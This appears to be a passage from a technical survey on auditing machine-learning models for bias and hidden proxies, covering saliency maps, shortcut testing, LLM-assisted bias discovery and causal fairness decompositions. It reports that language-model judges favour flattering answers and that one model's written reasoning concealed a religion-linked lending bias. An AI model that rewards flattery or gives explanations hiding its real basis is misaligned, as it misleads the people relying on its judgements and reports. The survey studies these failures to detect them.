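The same methods work when no protected group is involved. A preference model predicts which of two answers is better, and developers use such models to train or evaluate other models. If a preference model favors answers because they are long or flattering, it is relying on a shortcut, and models trained with it may learn to produce such answers.

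Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for five such features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to add more of it. The model may also change the tone or correct a mistake when it rewrites an answer, so they had it rewrite each new answer again without the added feature and compared the two rewritten versions. Since the model produced both versions, any other changes it tends to make should affect them about equally.

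These tests need a different standard from tests for race or sex, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Researchers had three people judge each pair of answers and counted how often a model disagreed with the majority. The models preferred answers with lists 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models, which score each answer, disagreed with them in only about 15 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

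The reward models' training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other answer had none. Even this slight preference may be enough for a model to learn jargon as a sign of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, so the extra training only partly fixed the problem. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

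### What a credible null result needs

Suppose the lender's language model gives each letter a score, and a tester finds no average difference between the two groups' names. The tester should have decided before the test what difference would matter, say 1 point. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the detection floor for n letters is 2.8 × 5/√n. With 100 letters, the floor is 1.4 points, which is too high. Lowering it to 1 point takes 196 letters.

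The 196 letters all have to be different. Running 20 letters ten times each gives a more precise result for those 20 but little information about other letters. Young and Matthews point out that with only six cases of their own, no difference, however large, could have stayed statistically significant after correction. For the same reason, each group needs several names, so that the result doesn't depend on a single name, such as Greg Baker.

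The tester can use an equivalence test to show that the difference is small, which a non-significant result does not establish. The test requires the whole 90 per cent interval to lie within the chosen limit. With 196 letters, the interval extends about 0.6 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.2 would pass, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.8, but an estimate of 0.5 would fail because its interval would reach 1.1.

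The tester also has to show that the test could have found a bias. Subtracting 1 point from every score given to a letter with a name from group A = 1 checks whether the statistical analysis can detect a bias, but not whether the model can infer the group from the names. Yang and colleagues checked their cue by swapping the gendered words and asking, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87 per cent of cases. The lender's tester could check the names in the same way, by asking the model to predict each applicant's group. If it cannot do this reliably, the null result shows only that the names were a poor cue.

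A counterfactual test also needs an outcome that can vary. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and the models repeated that number in 61 to 100 per cent of their answers. The test would have found almost no bias in any model, because the models were hardly estimating pain. A lender's model that approves nearly every letter would cause the same problem.

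A null result applies only to the configuration tested. When Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 12B through a commercial service instead of a compressed copy on their own computer, its pain ratings barely changed, but it recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. The service also used different software and a different prompt format, so the cause is unclear. The differences between patient groups did not detectably change, but a lender that tests one version of a model and deploys another cannot assume the same.

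## Searching for proxies that nobody suspected

A perturbation test can only check a factor that someone has thought of. Suppose the invented lender's language model gives lower scores to letters that mention taking the bus to work, and that applicants with A = 1 mention it more often. A tester who swaps only names and addresses will never find this, however many letters they use, because their edits never change whether a letter mentions the bus. They cannot try every possible edit, since letters differ in more ways than anyone could list.

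To find a proxy that nobody suspected, a tester first searches for candidates and then tests each one on fresh cases. False leads do little harm during the search if the tester does not mistake them for findings.

### Taking a model apart

Searching is easiest when the tester can read the model as a program. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, turned their definition of proxy use into an algorithm that examines every step of a model:

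1. List the steps, meaning every part of the formula or decision tree that produces a result of its own.
2. Measure how strongly each step's result is associated with the protected attribute.
3. Measure the step's influence. Replace its result for one person with its result for another person chosen at random, keep everything else the same, and record how often the final output changes.
4. Report every step whose association and influence both reach chosen minimums.

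In the lending example, the step that computes −20N has an association of 0.16 with the group. A second applicant chosen at random has a different value of N half the time. When the value differs, swapping it in changes the decision for about 90 per cent of applicants, so the step's influence is about 0.45. With the minimums for association and influence both set to 0.1, the algorithm would report the district even if nobody had suspected it. The tester still has to name the protected attribute and have records that include it.

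Because a step can combine several features, the algorithm can find complex proxies. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset to predict who had a high income, and withheld marital status. The algorithm first found relationship status, a more detailed version of the same information, so they removed it and retrained. The new tree contained a proxy that an analyst would be very unlikely to suspect. One step checked whether a person was 31 or younger, was of a particular sex and had a capital loss of no more than 1,882.50. The step's association with marital status and its influence were both about 0.1.

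Someone then has to judge whether the use of each proxy is appropriate. In a model that predicted which students' grades would suffer, the algorithm found that short study time was a proxy for drinking alcohol. The researchers considered this use appropriate, because study time is plainly relevant to grades. They were more concerned about a model for targeting contraceptive advertisements, trained on an Indonesian survey, in which low education was a proxy for religion.

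Datta and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every step that reaches both minimums. But it can miss weak proxies that each fall below the minimum, even when their combined influence is strong. The search can also take very long. In a linear formula, any group of terms counts as a step, so a formula with 30 terms has more than a billion steps. A neural network that classifies images performs millions of small calculations, few of which mean anything on their own, and checking every combination of them is infeasible.

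### Heat maps as detectors

For image models, testers have often used feature attribution, which gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the output. The scores form a heat map over the image, also called a saliency map. In principle, the map can reveal a shortcut that nobody guessed in advance. In a well-known 2019 case, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that heat maps highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and concluded that the model was relying on it.

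In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested post hoc explanations on models in which they had planted shortcuts. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85 per cent of them to that class. For comparison, they also trained models that did not rely on the signals.

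When the researchers knew to look for the tag, they could find it in the maps. On hand X-rays, maps from a model that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. But maps from a model that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a model with a planted shortcut, people who had not been warned about shortcuts gave a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so the explanations made them hesitate but not reject it. One kind, which lists the most influential training images, lowered the rating of a sound model by just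 as much. Among people told about possible shortcuts, only those using concept activation rejected the faulty model. That method measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has defined, so it is useful for confirming a shortcut the user already suspects.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more optimistic. It argued that some explanations may work even when the shortcut is unknown, and proposed a way to compare them. But a newer experiment casts doubt on the watermark story. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the data. In the first, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did.

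The models from the first version had learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in every model, including models that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-finding filter that doesn't use the model at all. A highlighted watermark is therefore a reasonable candidate for a proxy, but the highlighting is almost no evidence that the model uses it.

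Saliency maps can also miss a real shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that shortcuts often appear in different places in different images, and that explanations may not reveal them every time even when the model always uses them. One remedy is to automatically group the maps of many images and check for groups that suggest an odd strategy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that a leading tool of this kind performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the spurious pattern. Few images break the pattern when a shortcut is strong, so the tool works worst on the shortcuts that testers most need to find.

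Several methods from 2026 examine the model's internal features instead. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts, proposes some as spurious, then suppresses them to see whether the predictions improve. Heat maps lack this confirmation step. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that a model relies on for a class but that seldom occur with that class in unbiased data, and reports examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. *SPELUNKA* (2026) needs no labels. On a standard test set in which the type of bird is correlated with the background, it identified water, ocean, trees and forest. Researchers already knew about that shortcut, however, so finding it is weaker evidence for the method than finding and confirming an unknown one would be.

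### Race in medical images

A heat map can only show where in an image a model finds information, and some information isn't confined to a particular region. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally thought was almost impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from outside the training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

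The researchers then tested possible explanations for the models' ability to predict race from medical images, and no single one accounted for it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. When the researchers removed information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. The models usually did nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and they still did well on images filtered so heavily that people could see no anatomy. Covering the regions that heat maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

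Later work suggests that models detect race from how hospitals take and process images. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), Burns and colleagues could identify race using only a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, and the position from which the X-ray was taken also contributes a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes the differences between two sets of X-rays in words, compared White and Asian patients and concluded that non-biological differences largely explain the predictions. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion for heart ultrasound, after its models predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well to another institution.

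These explanations are not fully settled. Gichoya and colleagues found that models could still predict race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between sites cannot fully explain the predictions. Describing how two sets of images differ also doesn't show which differences the model uses. Someone would have to change those differences and run the model again to find out.

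Newer models still have this ability. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a general-purpose X-ray model with three experienced radiologists, who judged age, sex and race from 480 chest X-rays. The model encoded more of this information than the radiologists could detect. None of this shows that a diagnostic model uses race, and a tester cannot simply edit the image to find out if nobody can see or locate the cue.

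### Letting a generator make the edit

A tester can ask a generative model for a version of an image that the classifier would label differently, without specifying what to change. The tester then compares the new image with the original and tries to name what changed.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined this kind of search with a proper confirmation. They rebuilt COVID-19 classifiers like those many groups were publishing at the time. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease. The models lost half of their predictive performance on images from other sources.

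To find out why, the team trained a pair of networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, and altered the borders of the image. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, but so many features had changed at once that the team could not tell from this test which ones mattered.

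The researchers therefore swapped only the side markers between a positive and a negative image. As a baseline, they swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping the patches did. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models used how patients were positioned.

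The team also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both of its datasets. If either is related to the disease in the same way at another hospital, a model that uses it will do well there too, so testing at other hospitals may not reveal the problem.

Some later tools look for shortcuts in the data before anyone builds a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to one property, such as sharpness. In a popular COVID-19 dataset compiled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative images. The detectors found no such difference in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those datasets could still contain shortcuts that the detectors weren't built to find. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality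 Control of Chest Radiographs* introduced free software that checks large collections of X-rays and selects some for people to review.

Newer generators start from the classifier under test. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes a method that Lang and colleagues published in 2024 for eye photographs and chest X-rays. They trained a classifier, then trained an image generator to work with it, and automatically picked out the visual attributes that mattered most to the classifier. Experts then viewed images in which each attribute varied, and proposed explanations. The review notes that the method does not establish causes, and experts can only name a change they can see.

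The generator may also make unwanted changes. *RoentMod* (2025), which edits chest X-rays from written instructions, criticises an earlier approach for inventing features. Making the images more realistic only partly helps. In a 2025 study of retinal scans, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones, but a generator trained on real images can also learn their accidental correlations.

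This could go wrong with collapsed lungs. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models detect them well partly because some patients already have a chest drain, which is the treatment. A generator trained on many such X-rays might add a drain whenever it adds a collapsed lung. The image would look realistic, but the tester would not know whether the drain or the collapsed lung had changed the classifier's answer. It would help to paste a drain into an otherwise unchanged image and compare the effect with that of pasting in an irrelevant object.

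### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

When nobody can isolate the cue in the image, a tester can change the model instead. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this for age and race. Their method needs a suspected attribute but not a suspected feature:

1. Train a network to detect a disease and, at the same time, to predict the attribute from the same internal features.
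2. Repeat the training many times, rewarding good predictions of the attribute in some runs and penalising them in others, so that the models encode it to different degrees.
3. Measure how well each model's features reveal the attribute, and how much its error rates depend on it.
4. Check whether the models that encode the attribute more strongly are also the less fair ones.

The researchers trained 125 models to detect fluid around the lungs. Patients with the condition were on average about three years older than those without it, and models that encoded age more strongly tended to be slightly less fair, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The researchers then removed some patients from the training data to widen the age difference to 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they instead matched the ages of the two groups, the correlation was no longer significant. The method's results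 therefore changed with the strength of the shortcut, which the researchers controlled.

The same experiment shows why a probe for age would not have been enough. Some models trained on the matched data and some trained on the distorted data encoded age equally well, predicting it to within about nine years. Yet performance differed by an average of 1.6 per cent per decade of age in the models trained on matched data, compared with 47 per cent in those trained on distorted data.

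On another dataset, models for detecting an enlarged heart were less fair when they encoded race more strongly, and some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original. A skin-disease model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but varying how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the worse performance, and suggested that acne may look different at different ages or that the labels may vary in quality.

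These verdicts rest on similar results. The correlation that counted as a shortcut was 0.22 (p = 0.02), while the correlation for acne was 0.18 (p = 0.07). With more training runs, acne might also have counted as a shortcut. The test also does not measure how much harm a shortcut does, and it can mislead if training does not vary the encoding widely or if some groups are small.

More recent results suggest that the choice of fairness measure matters. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models. At one hospital, none showed a significant difference in AUC between races, but 107 had significantly different false positive rates. The models ranked patients about equally well within each group, but one group's scores ran higher, so a shared threshold produced more false alarms in that group. Shortcut testing that measured fairness by AUC could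 have missed this. The AUC comparison also had little statistical power, since a typical model needed a difference of about 0.08 to reach significance.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) returns to heat maps to try to show where in an image a shortcut lies. It builds on earlier work that compared maps for Alzheimer's disease with maps for sex and race, and took their similarity as a sign that the disease classifiers used those attributes. The experiment by Clark and colleagues is a reason for caution about this inference, since two maps could be similar only because both highlight the most conspicuous structures in a scan.

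### Asking a language model for suspects

Text is easier to edit than an X-ray, and a language model can suggest what to edit. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole process for models that make yes-or-no decisions and write out their reasoning first:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar texts and show three from each to a language model, which proposes factors that might affect the decision.
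2. Have a language model write two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less.
3. Have another model check the edits, and drop any factor whose edits change too much else.
4. Run the model under test on both versions, and count the pairs in which only one version succeeds.
5. Drop factors that the model gives as a reason in more than 30 per cent of the pairs whose decision changed.
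6. Report a factor if the changes favour one version by more than chance would explain.

The language model proposes factors from only 30 applications, without their decisions, while the tests use between 766 and 2,500 applications. The evidence used to test the factors is therefore largely different from the evidence used to propose them.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Like earlier researchers who had searched by hand, they found that models favoured women and minority applicants, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring. They also found effects that nobody had suspected. One model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the advertised job did not mention languages. Three models were 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points more likely to approve a loan when the application showed good English, and two of those also favoured a formal tone.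 Good English could be a proxy for being born in the country, so a lender would want to know about this effect.

A model's written reasoning can hide such an effect. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants with a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in the one it rejected and as acceptable in the one it approved.

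The researchers tested what the method misses by instructing a model to favour or penalise 20 factors, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases, missing 15 per cent, and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. It probably misses a larger share of the biases a model picks up in training, because those may be weaker than biases that come from an explicit instruction.

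The edits are the weakest part. The check in step 3 removed 42 per cent of the proposed factors, and some faulty edits probably got through. Rewriting an application in poorer English is also likely to make it less formal. Both Gemma models showed effects of similar size for English and for tone (3.5 and 3.3 points in one, 4.8 and 4.4 in the other), so the two discoveries may partly reflect the same effect.

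A lender looking for proxies should also change step 5, which sets aside every factor openly given as a reason in a model's output, because an effect can be unacceptable even when the output mentions it. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in admissions largely because its output mentioned applicants' demographics so often. The seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

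Above all, the method cannot test a factor that the language model doesn't propose. If none of the 30 letters mentioned a bus, the lender's tester would probably still miss it. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest adding ideas from people who know the field.

### The cost of testing many candidates

Each additional candidate could produce another false alarm. Suppose the lender's tester checks 100 factors that have no effect and accepts any result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. The tester should expect five false findings, and if the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is over 99 per cent.

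The Bonferroni correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, a result passes only if chance would produce it less than 5 times in 10,000. This stricter threshold requires more data. The lender's single planned test needed 196 letters to detect a 1-point effect, but each test needs 467 letters when there are 100 candidates and about 730 when there are 10,000.

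The number of letters needed per candidate rises slowly as more candidates are tested, but every candidate needs its own edited pairs. Testing 100 candidates takes 93,400 scores, and testing 10,000 takes more than 14 million. Toolkits such as *SHORTKIT-ML*, which combines several methods for detecting shortcuts in medical images, can also add comparisons, because each method produces a separate result for each attribute.

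A short first round reduces the number of scores needed. The tester could try each of the 100 factors on 50 letters, keep those whose results would occur by chance less than one time in five, and test these on new letters. About 20 harmless factors would pass the first round, and the whole process would need roughly 25,000 scores. But the first round would discard a factor with a real 1-point effect about 45 per cent of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues instead check the results as they accumulate and stop testing a factor once the answer is clear or significance has become very unlikely, which saved about a third of the cost.

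Strict thresholds also exaggerate the effects that pass. If the lender tested 100 factors on only 196 letters each, no difference smaller than 1.24 points could reach significance. A true effect of 1 point would be reported only when the sample happened to overstate it. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their procedure discards borderline results. This is good reason to think they missed some biases, but the sizes of the ones they found are more likely to be too high. A third of their reported effects also have 95 per cent intervals that include zero. Measuring each surviving factor again on new applications would give a fairer estimate of its effect and show which effects are real.

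## Tracing a protected attribute's influence through a causal graph

Flipping the protected attribute A in the invented lender's files changes no score, because the formula does not contain A. With a causal graph, the tester can instead change A, update income and district along the arrows that lead out of A, and recompute the score. The result depends on both the graph and the model.

### Labelling the variables

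In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. Women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department they were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men. Whether this was discrimination depends partly on whether it is acceptable for gender to affect admission through the choice of department.

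*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows "unresolved discrimination" if a chain of arrows runs to it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable. In the Berkeley example, if department is resolving, only a direct arrow from gender to admission would be unresolved discrimination.

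This is the sceptic's view, in which every path is suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a benevolent view, which allows every path except those that pass through a variable labelled as a proxy, meaning one that the attribute influences and that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. If the lender's tester labels income as resolving and district as a proxy, both views rule out the same path, from A through N to S. If the tester labels nothing, the sceptic's view rules out both paths and the benevolent view rules out neither.

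A path through a proxy may have no overall effect, because two influences can cancel. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore define proxy discrimination by an intervention. A prediction R is free of it, for a proxy P, if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′,

where the outer P stands for probability. The lender's model fails, because the mean score is 42.5 when the tester puts everyone in a listed district and 62.5 when the tester puts everyone outside one. The test sets the district and not the group, so nobody has to decide what it would mean to change a person's race.

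### Cancelling a proxy's influence

Kilbertus and colleagues also give a procedure for building a model that passes:

1. In the equations, set the proxy to a fixed value p.
2. Substitute the equations into one another until the prediction depends only on p and on variables that have no causes in the graph.
3. Choose the weights so that p drops out.
4. Train the remaining weights on the data, keeping to that constraint.

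In the worked example, the proxy P influences a feature X with strength β, and the prediction is the weighted sum λ_P P + λ_X X. Setting P to a value p and substituting the equation for X gives p a total weight of λ_P + λ_X β. This weight is zero when λ_P = −λ_X β. The prediction is then λ_X(X − βP), so the model may use X only after subtracting the part that came from the proxy.

For the lender, district has no effect on income, so β is zero and the district's weight must also be zero. The score becomes 40 + 0.5I, and deleting the district column is enough.

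Now suppose that living in a listed district also lowered a person's income by 10, perhaps because jobs there pay badly. A listed address would then lower the score by 20 points directly and by 5 more through income, and deleting the column would remove only the 20. Removing all of a proxy's influence can therefore require keeping it as an input. Here, the lender would have to give the column a weight of +5 to cancel the effect through income.

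The correction has to use the causal effect of district on income, which can differ from the income gap in the files. In the original example, people in listed districts earn 6 less on average only because A influences both district and income. A lender that mistook this gap for an effect would add 3 points for a listed address, creating a new dependence on district in the opposite direction. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against this mistake because subtracting whatever a proxy predicts is an obvious way to clean a feature.

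Unresolved discrimination is harder to remove. Suppose the lender accepts the district but objects to group's influence on income. It can drop income, or add 5 points for every applicant with A = 1 to offset the 10 they lose in income. The second option keeps the information in income but requires A as an input, which US law does not allow in credit scoring.

### One applicant in another world

These definitions compare whole populations. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead asked what would have happened to a particular person. Take an applicant with A = 1, an income of 38 and an address in a listed district. She scores 40 + 19 − 20 = 39, and the lender refuses her. Computing her score in the other group takes three steps:

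1. Infer the noise. Her group earns 40 on average, so her income noise is −2.
2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and leave the noise alone.
3. Recompute. Her income becomes 50 − 2 = 48. Her score is 64 without the district penalty and 44 with it.

Which score she gets depends on where she would have lived, so the tester also needs an equation for the district. In a simple one, each person has a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and lives in a listed district if u is below 0.2 + 0.6A. This reproduces the 20 and 80 per cent in the files. Her actual address shows that her u is below 0.8, and she would still live in a listed district only if it were below 0.2. The probability of that is one in four, so her expected score is 59. Other equations fit the files equally well and put the probability anywhere between zero and one in four.

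For this applicant, whose recorded features are x, counterfactual fairness requires that

P(S_{A←0}(U) = s | x, A = 1) = P(S_{A←1}(U) = s | x, A = 1) for every score s.

Here U stands for all the noise, and S_{A←0}(U) is the score the equations give after the tester sets A to 0. The terms after the bar describe her real file, which the tester uses to infer U. The lender's model violates the condition because she scores 39 in one world and 44 or 64 in the other.

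Kusner and colleagues considered comparing only a model's average predictions with everyone set to A = 0 and with everyone set to A = 1. They rejected this test because a model could pass it while strongly favouring half of the people and strongly penalising the other half.

The easiest way to satisfy their definition is to use only information that A does not influence. No column in the lender's files meets this condition, but the income noise does, and the lender can calculate it from income and group. For example, a score of 40 + 0.5(I + 10A) gives the applicant 64 in both worlds. This model again needs A as an input.

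Leaving the protected attribute out can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, members of one race are more likely to drive red cars, and so are aggressive drivers of any race. Race has no connection with aggressive driving or accidents. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge that race. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both colour and race gives race a weight that exactly cancels its influence on colour, which makes the prediction fair. The same regression is unfair if race or car colour also affects the outcome.

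Kusner and colleagues tested their method by predicting first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They believed that race and sex influenced every grade and test score in the data, so none was safe to use unadjusted. One of their models inferred a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, from the grades and test scores. Another used residuals, the parts of each student's college grades and entrance test score that race and sex did not predict.

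| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 |
| Residuals | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The two counterfactually fair models had errors about 5 and 6 per cent larger than the model with every feature. It is hard to tell how much predictive value they kept without knowing the error of a guess that ignores all the features. When the researchers simulated students with a different race, the predictions of the model with all features shifted, and those of the model without race and sex shifted less. Changing sex made little difference because sex was only weakly linked to the marks. The simulation assumed the causal model with hidden knowledge, so it shows how the predictors would behave if that model were right. Kusner and colleagues accept that even experiments cannot in general refute a causal model's equations.

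### Splitting a gap into paths

Counterfactual fairness considers the combined effect of all paths from A, so it can miss an unfair effect that another path cancels out. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a company where women do their work better than men and deserve one unit more pay, but the executive who sets salaries adds one unit to men's pay. Every employee would earn the same if they were of the other sex, so the salaries are counterfactually fair even though the company underpays women for their work. In Kusner and colleagues' path-dependent version of the definition, the analyst names the unfair paths and changes the attribute along only those. The company fails this version if the analyst counts the direct path from sex to salary as unfair.

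A path-specific effect is the change that travels along chosen arrows. Write I₁ and N₁ for the income and district a person would have with A = 1, I₀ and N₀ for those they would have with A = 0, and S(I, N) for the lender's formula. Starting from A = 1, the two effects on the mean score are

through district: E[S(I₁, N₀)] − E[S(I₁, N₁)] = 56 − 44 = 12

through income: E[S(I₀, N₀)] − E[S(I₁, N₀)] = 61 − 56 = 5.

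They add up to the 17-point gap.

Because the formula only adds and subtracts, the tester can change either path first and get the same split, but the order matters for approvals. If the income noise follows the bell curve used earlier, the approval rates differ by 61.7 percentage points. Changing the district path first attributes 57.3 points to district and 4.4 to income, while changing the income path first attributes 50.4 to district and 11.3 to income. Income's share depends on whether the district penalty is still in place, because a higher income lifts more applicants over the threshold when many of them have the penalty. A report that gives one split of an approval gap should also state the order.

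Plečko and Bareinboim use a more general split that does not require every arrow. They sort the variables into the protected attribute A, the outcome Y, the mediators W, which A may influence, and the confounders Z, which it does not influence but which may be associated with it. The gap E[Y | A = 0] − E[Y | A = 1] then has three parts. With the signs arranged so that they add up, these are

direct effect = E[Y_{0,W₁} | A = 1] − E[Y₁ | A = 1]

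indirect effect = E[Y₀ | A = 1] − E[Y_{0,W₁} | A = 1]

spurious effect = E[Y₀ | A = 0] − E[Y₀ | A = 1].

Y₀ is the outcome a person would have with A = 0. Y_{0,W₁} is the outcome if A were 0 but the mediators kept the values they have when A is 1. The direct effect measures how outcomes for members of group 1 change when the decision treats them as if A were 0 but their qualifications stay the same. The indirect effect measures the further change when their qualifications also take the values they would have with A = 0. The spurious effect is the remaining difference between group 1 with A set to 0 and group 0, which arises because the groups already differed in other ways.

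In the lending example, the direct effect is zero, the indirect effect is 17 and the spurious effect is zero. These values depend on the arrow from A to N. If applicants instead inherited both their group and their neighbourhood from their parents, neighbourhood would be a confounder. Changing A would raise incomes but would not change where anyone lives, so the indirect effect would be 5 and the spurious effect 12. The files could look the same in both cases. Researchers draw this arrow differently. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder, whereas in a policing example from Kusner and colleagues, race influences where people live because of historically segregated housing.

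### A procedure for an audit

Plečko and Bareinboim turn these effects into what they call a Fairness Cookbook, which ties them to two doctrines of US law: disparate impact, and disparate treatment, which concerns decisions that use the attribute itself. Somewhat simplified, the steps are:

1. Sort the variables into the four groups, and check for hidden common causes that link one group to another.
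2. Decide whether business necessity justifies differences that come through the mediators, the confounders, both or neither.
3. Estimate the direct effect and its 95 per cent interval. An interval that excludes zero is evidence of disparate treatment.
4. Estimate the indirect and spurious effects. For any that business necessity does not cover, an interval that excludes zero is evidence of disparate impact.

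If the average direct effect is near zero, the tester repeats step 3 among people with the same values of the confounders, because opposite effects in different groups can cancel. In one example, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. The direct effect is zero when averaged over everyone, but it is 3.6 points among female applicants, who tend to be younger, and 20 points among young applicants. Direct and indirect effects can also depend on which the tester changes first, so the procedure averages the results from both orders.

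They applied the procedure to 2018 US census data on government employees, where men earned $14,000 a year more than women on average. The mediators were family status, education and job details, and the confounders were age, race and nationality. The direct effect was $9,980 ± $1,049 and the indirect effect was $5,126 ± $778. The spurious effect is printed as −$1,675 ± $955, but the minus sign is probably a misprint. The paper's formula subtracts this term, so the effects as printed add up to about $16,800. With the sign reversed, the total is about $13,400, which is much closer to the observed gap, and the spurious effect slightly narrows that gap.

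The direct effect is the largest part, but "direct" means only that it does not pass through a recorded mediator. It would also include the effect of any relevant difference between men and women that the data omit. A tester with a finished model can check the list of inputs to see whether the model can use the attribute directly.

Plečko and Bareinboim treated the spurious part of the pay gap as acceptable and the indirect part as evidence of discrimination. An employer might defend paying people differently based on education and job type, but the same group of mediators includes marital status, which is much harder to defend. The basic procedure can only accept or reject the whole group. The invented lender would have the same difficulty with income and district, and would need the finer split into 12 and 5.

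The procedure also works on a model's predictions. Plečko and Bareinboim used it to examine three standard methods for equalising average predictions between groups on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. All three methods greatly reduced the total racial gap, but direct, indirect and spurious effects remained and partly offset one another. They also prove that, for linear models with randomly drawn causal strengths, the most accurate predictor with no total gap almost never has zero for all three effects. The lender, for example, could equalise the two groups' mean scores by adding 17 points to every score in group A = 1, but a direct effect of −17 would then be cancelling an indirect effect of 17.

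### Which paths are acceptable

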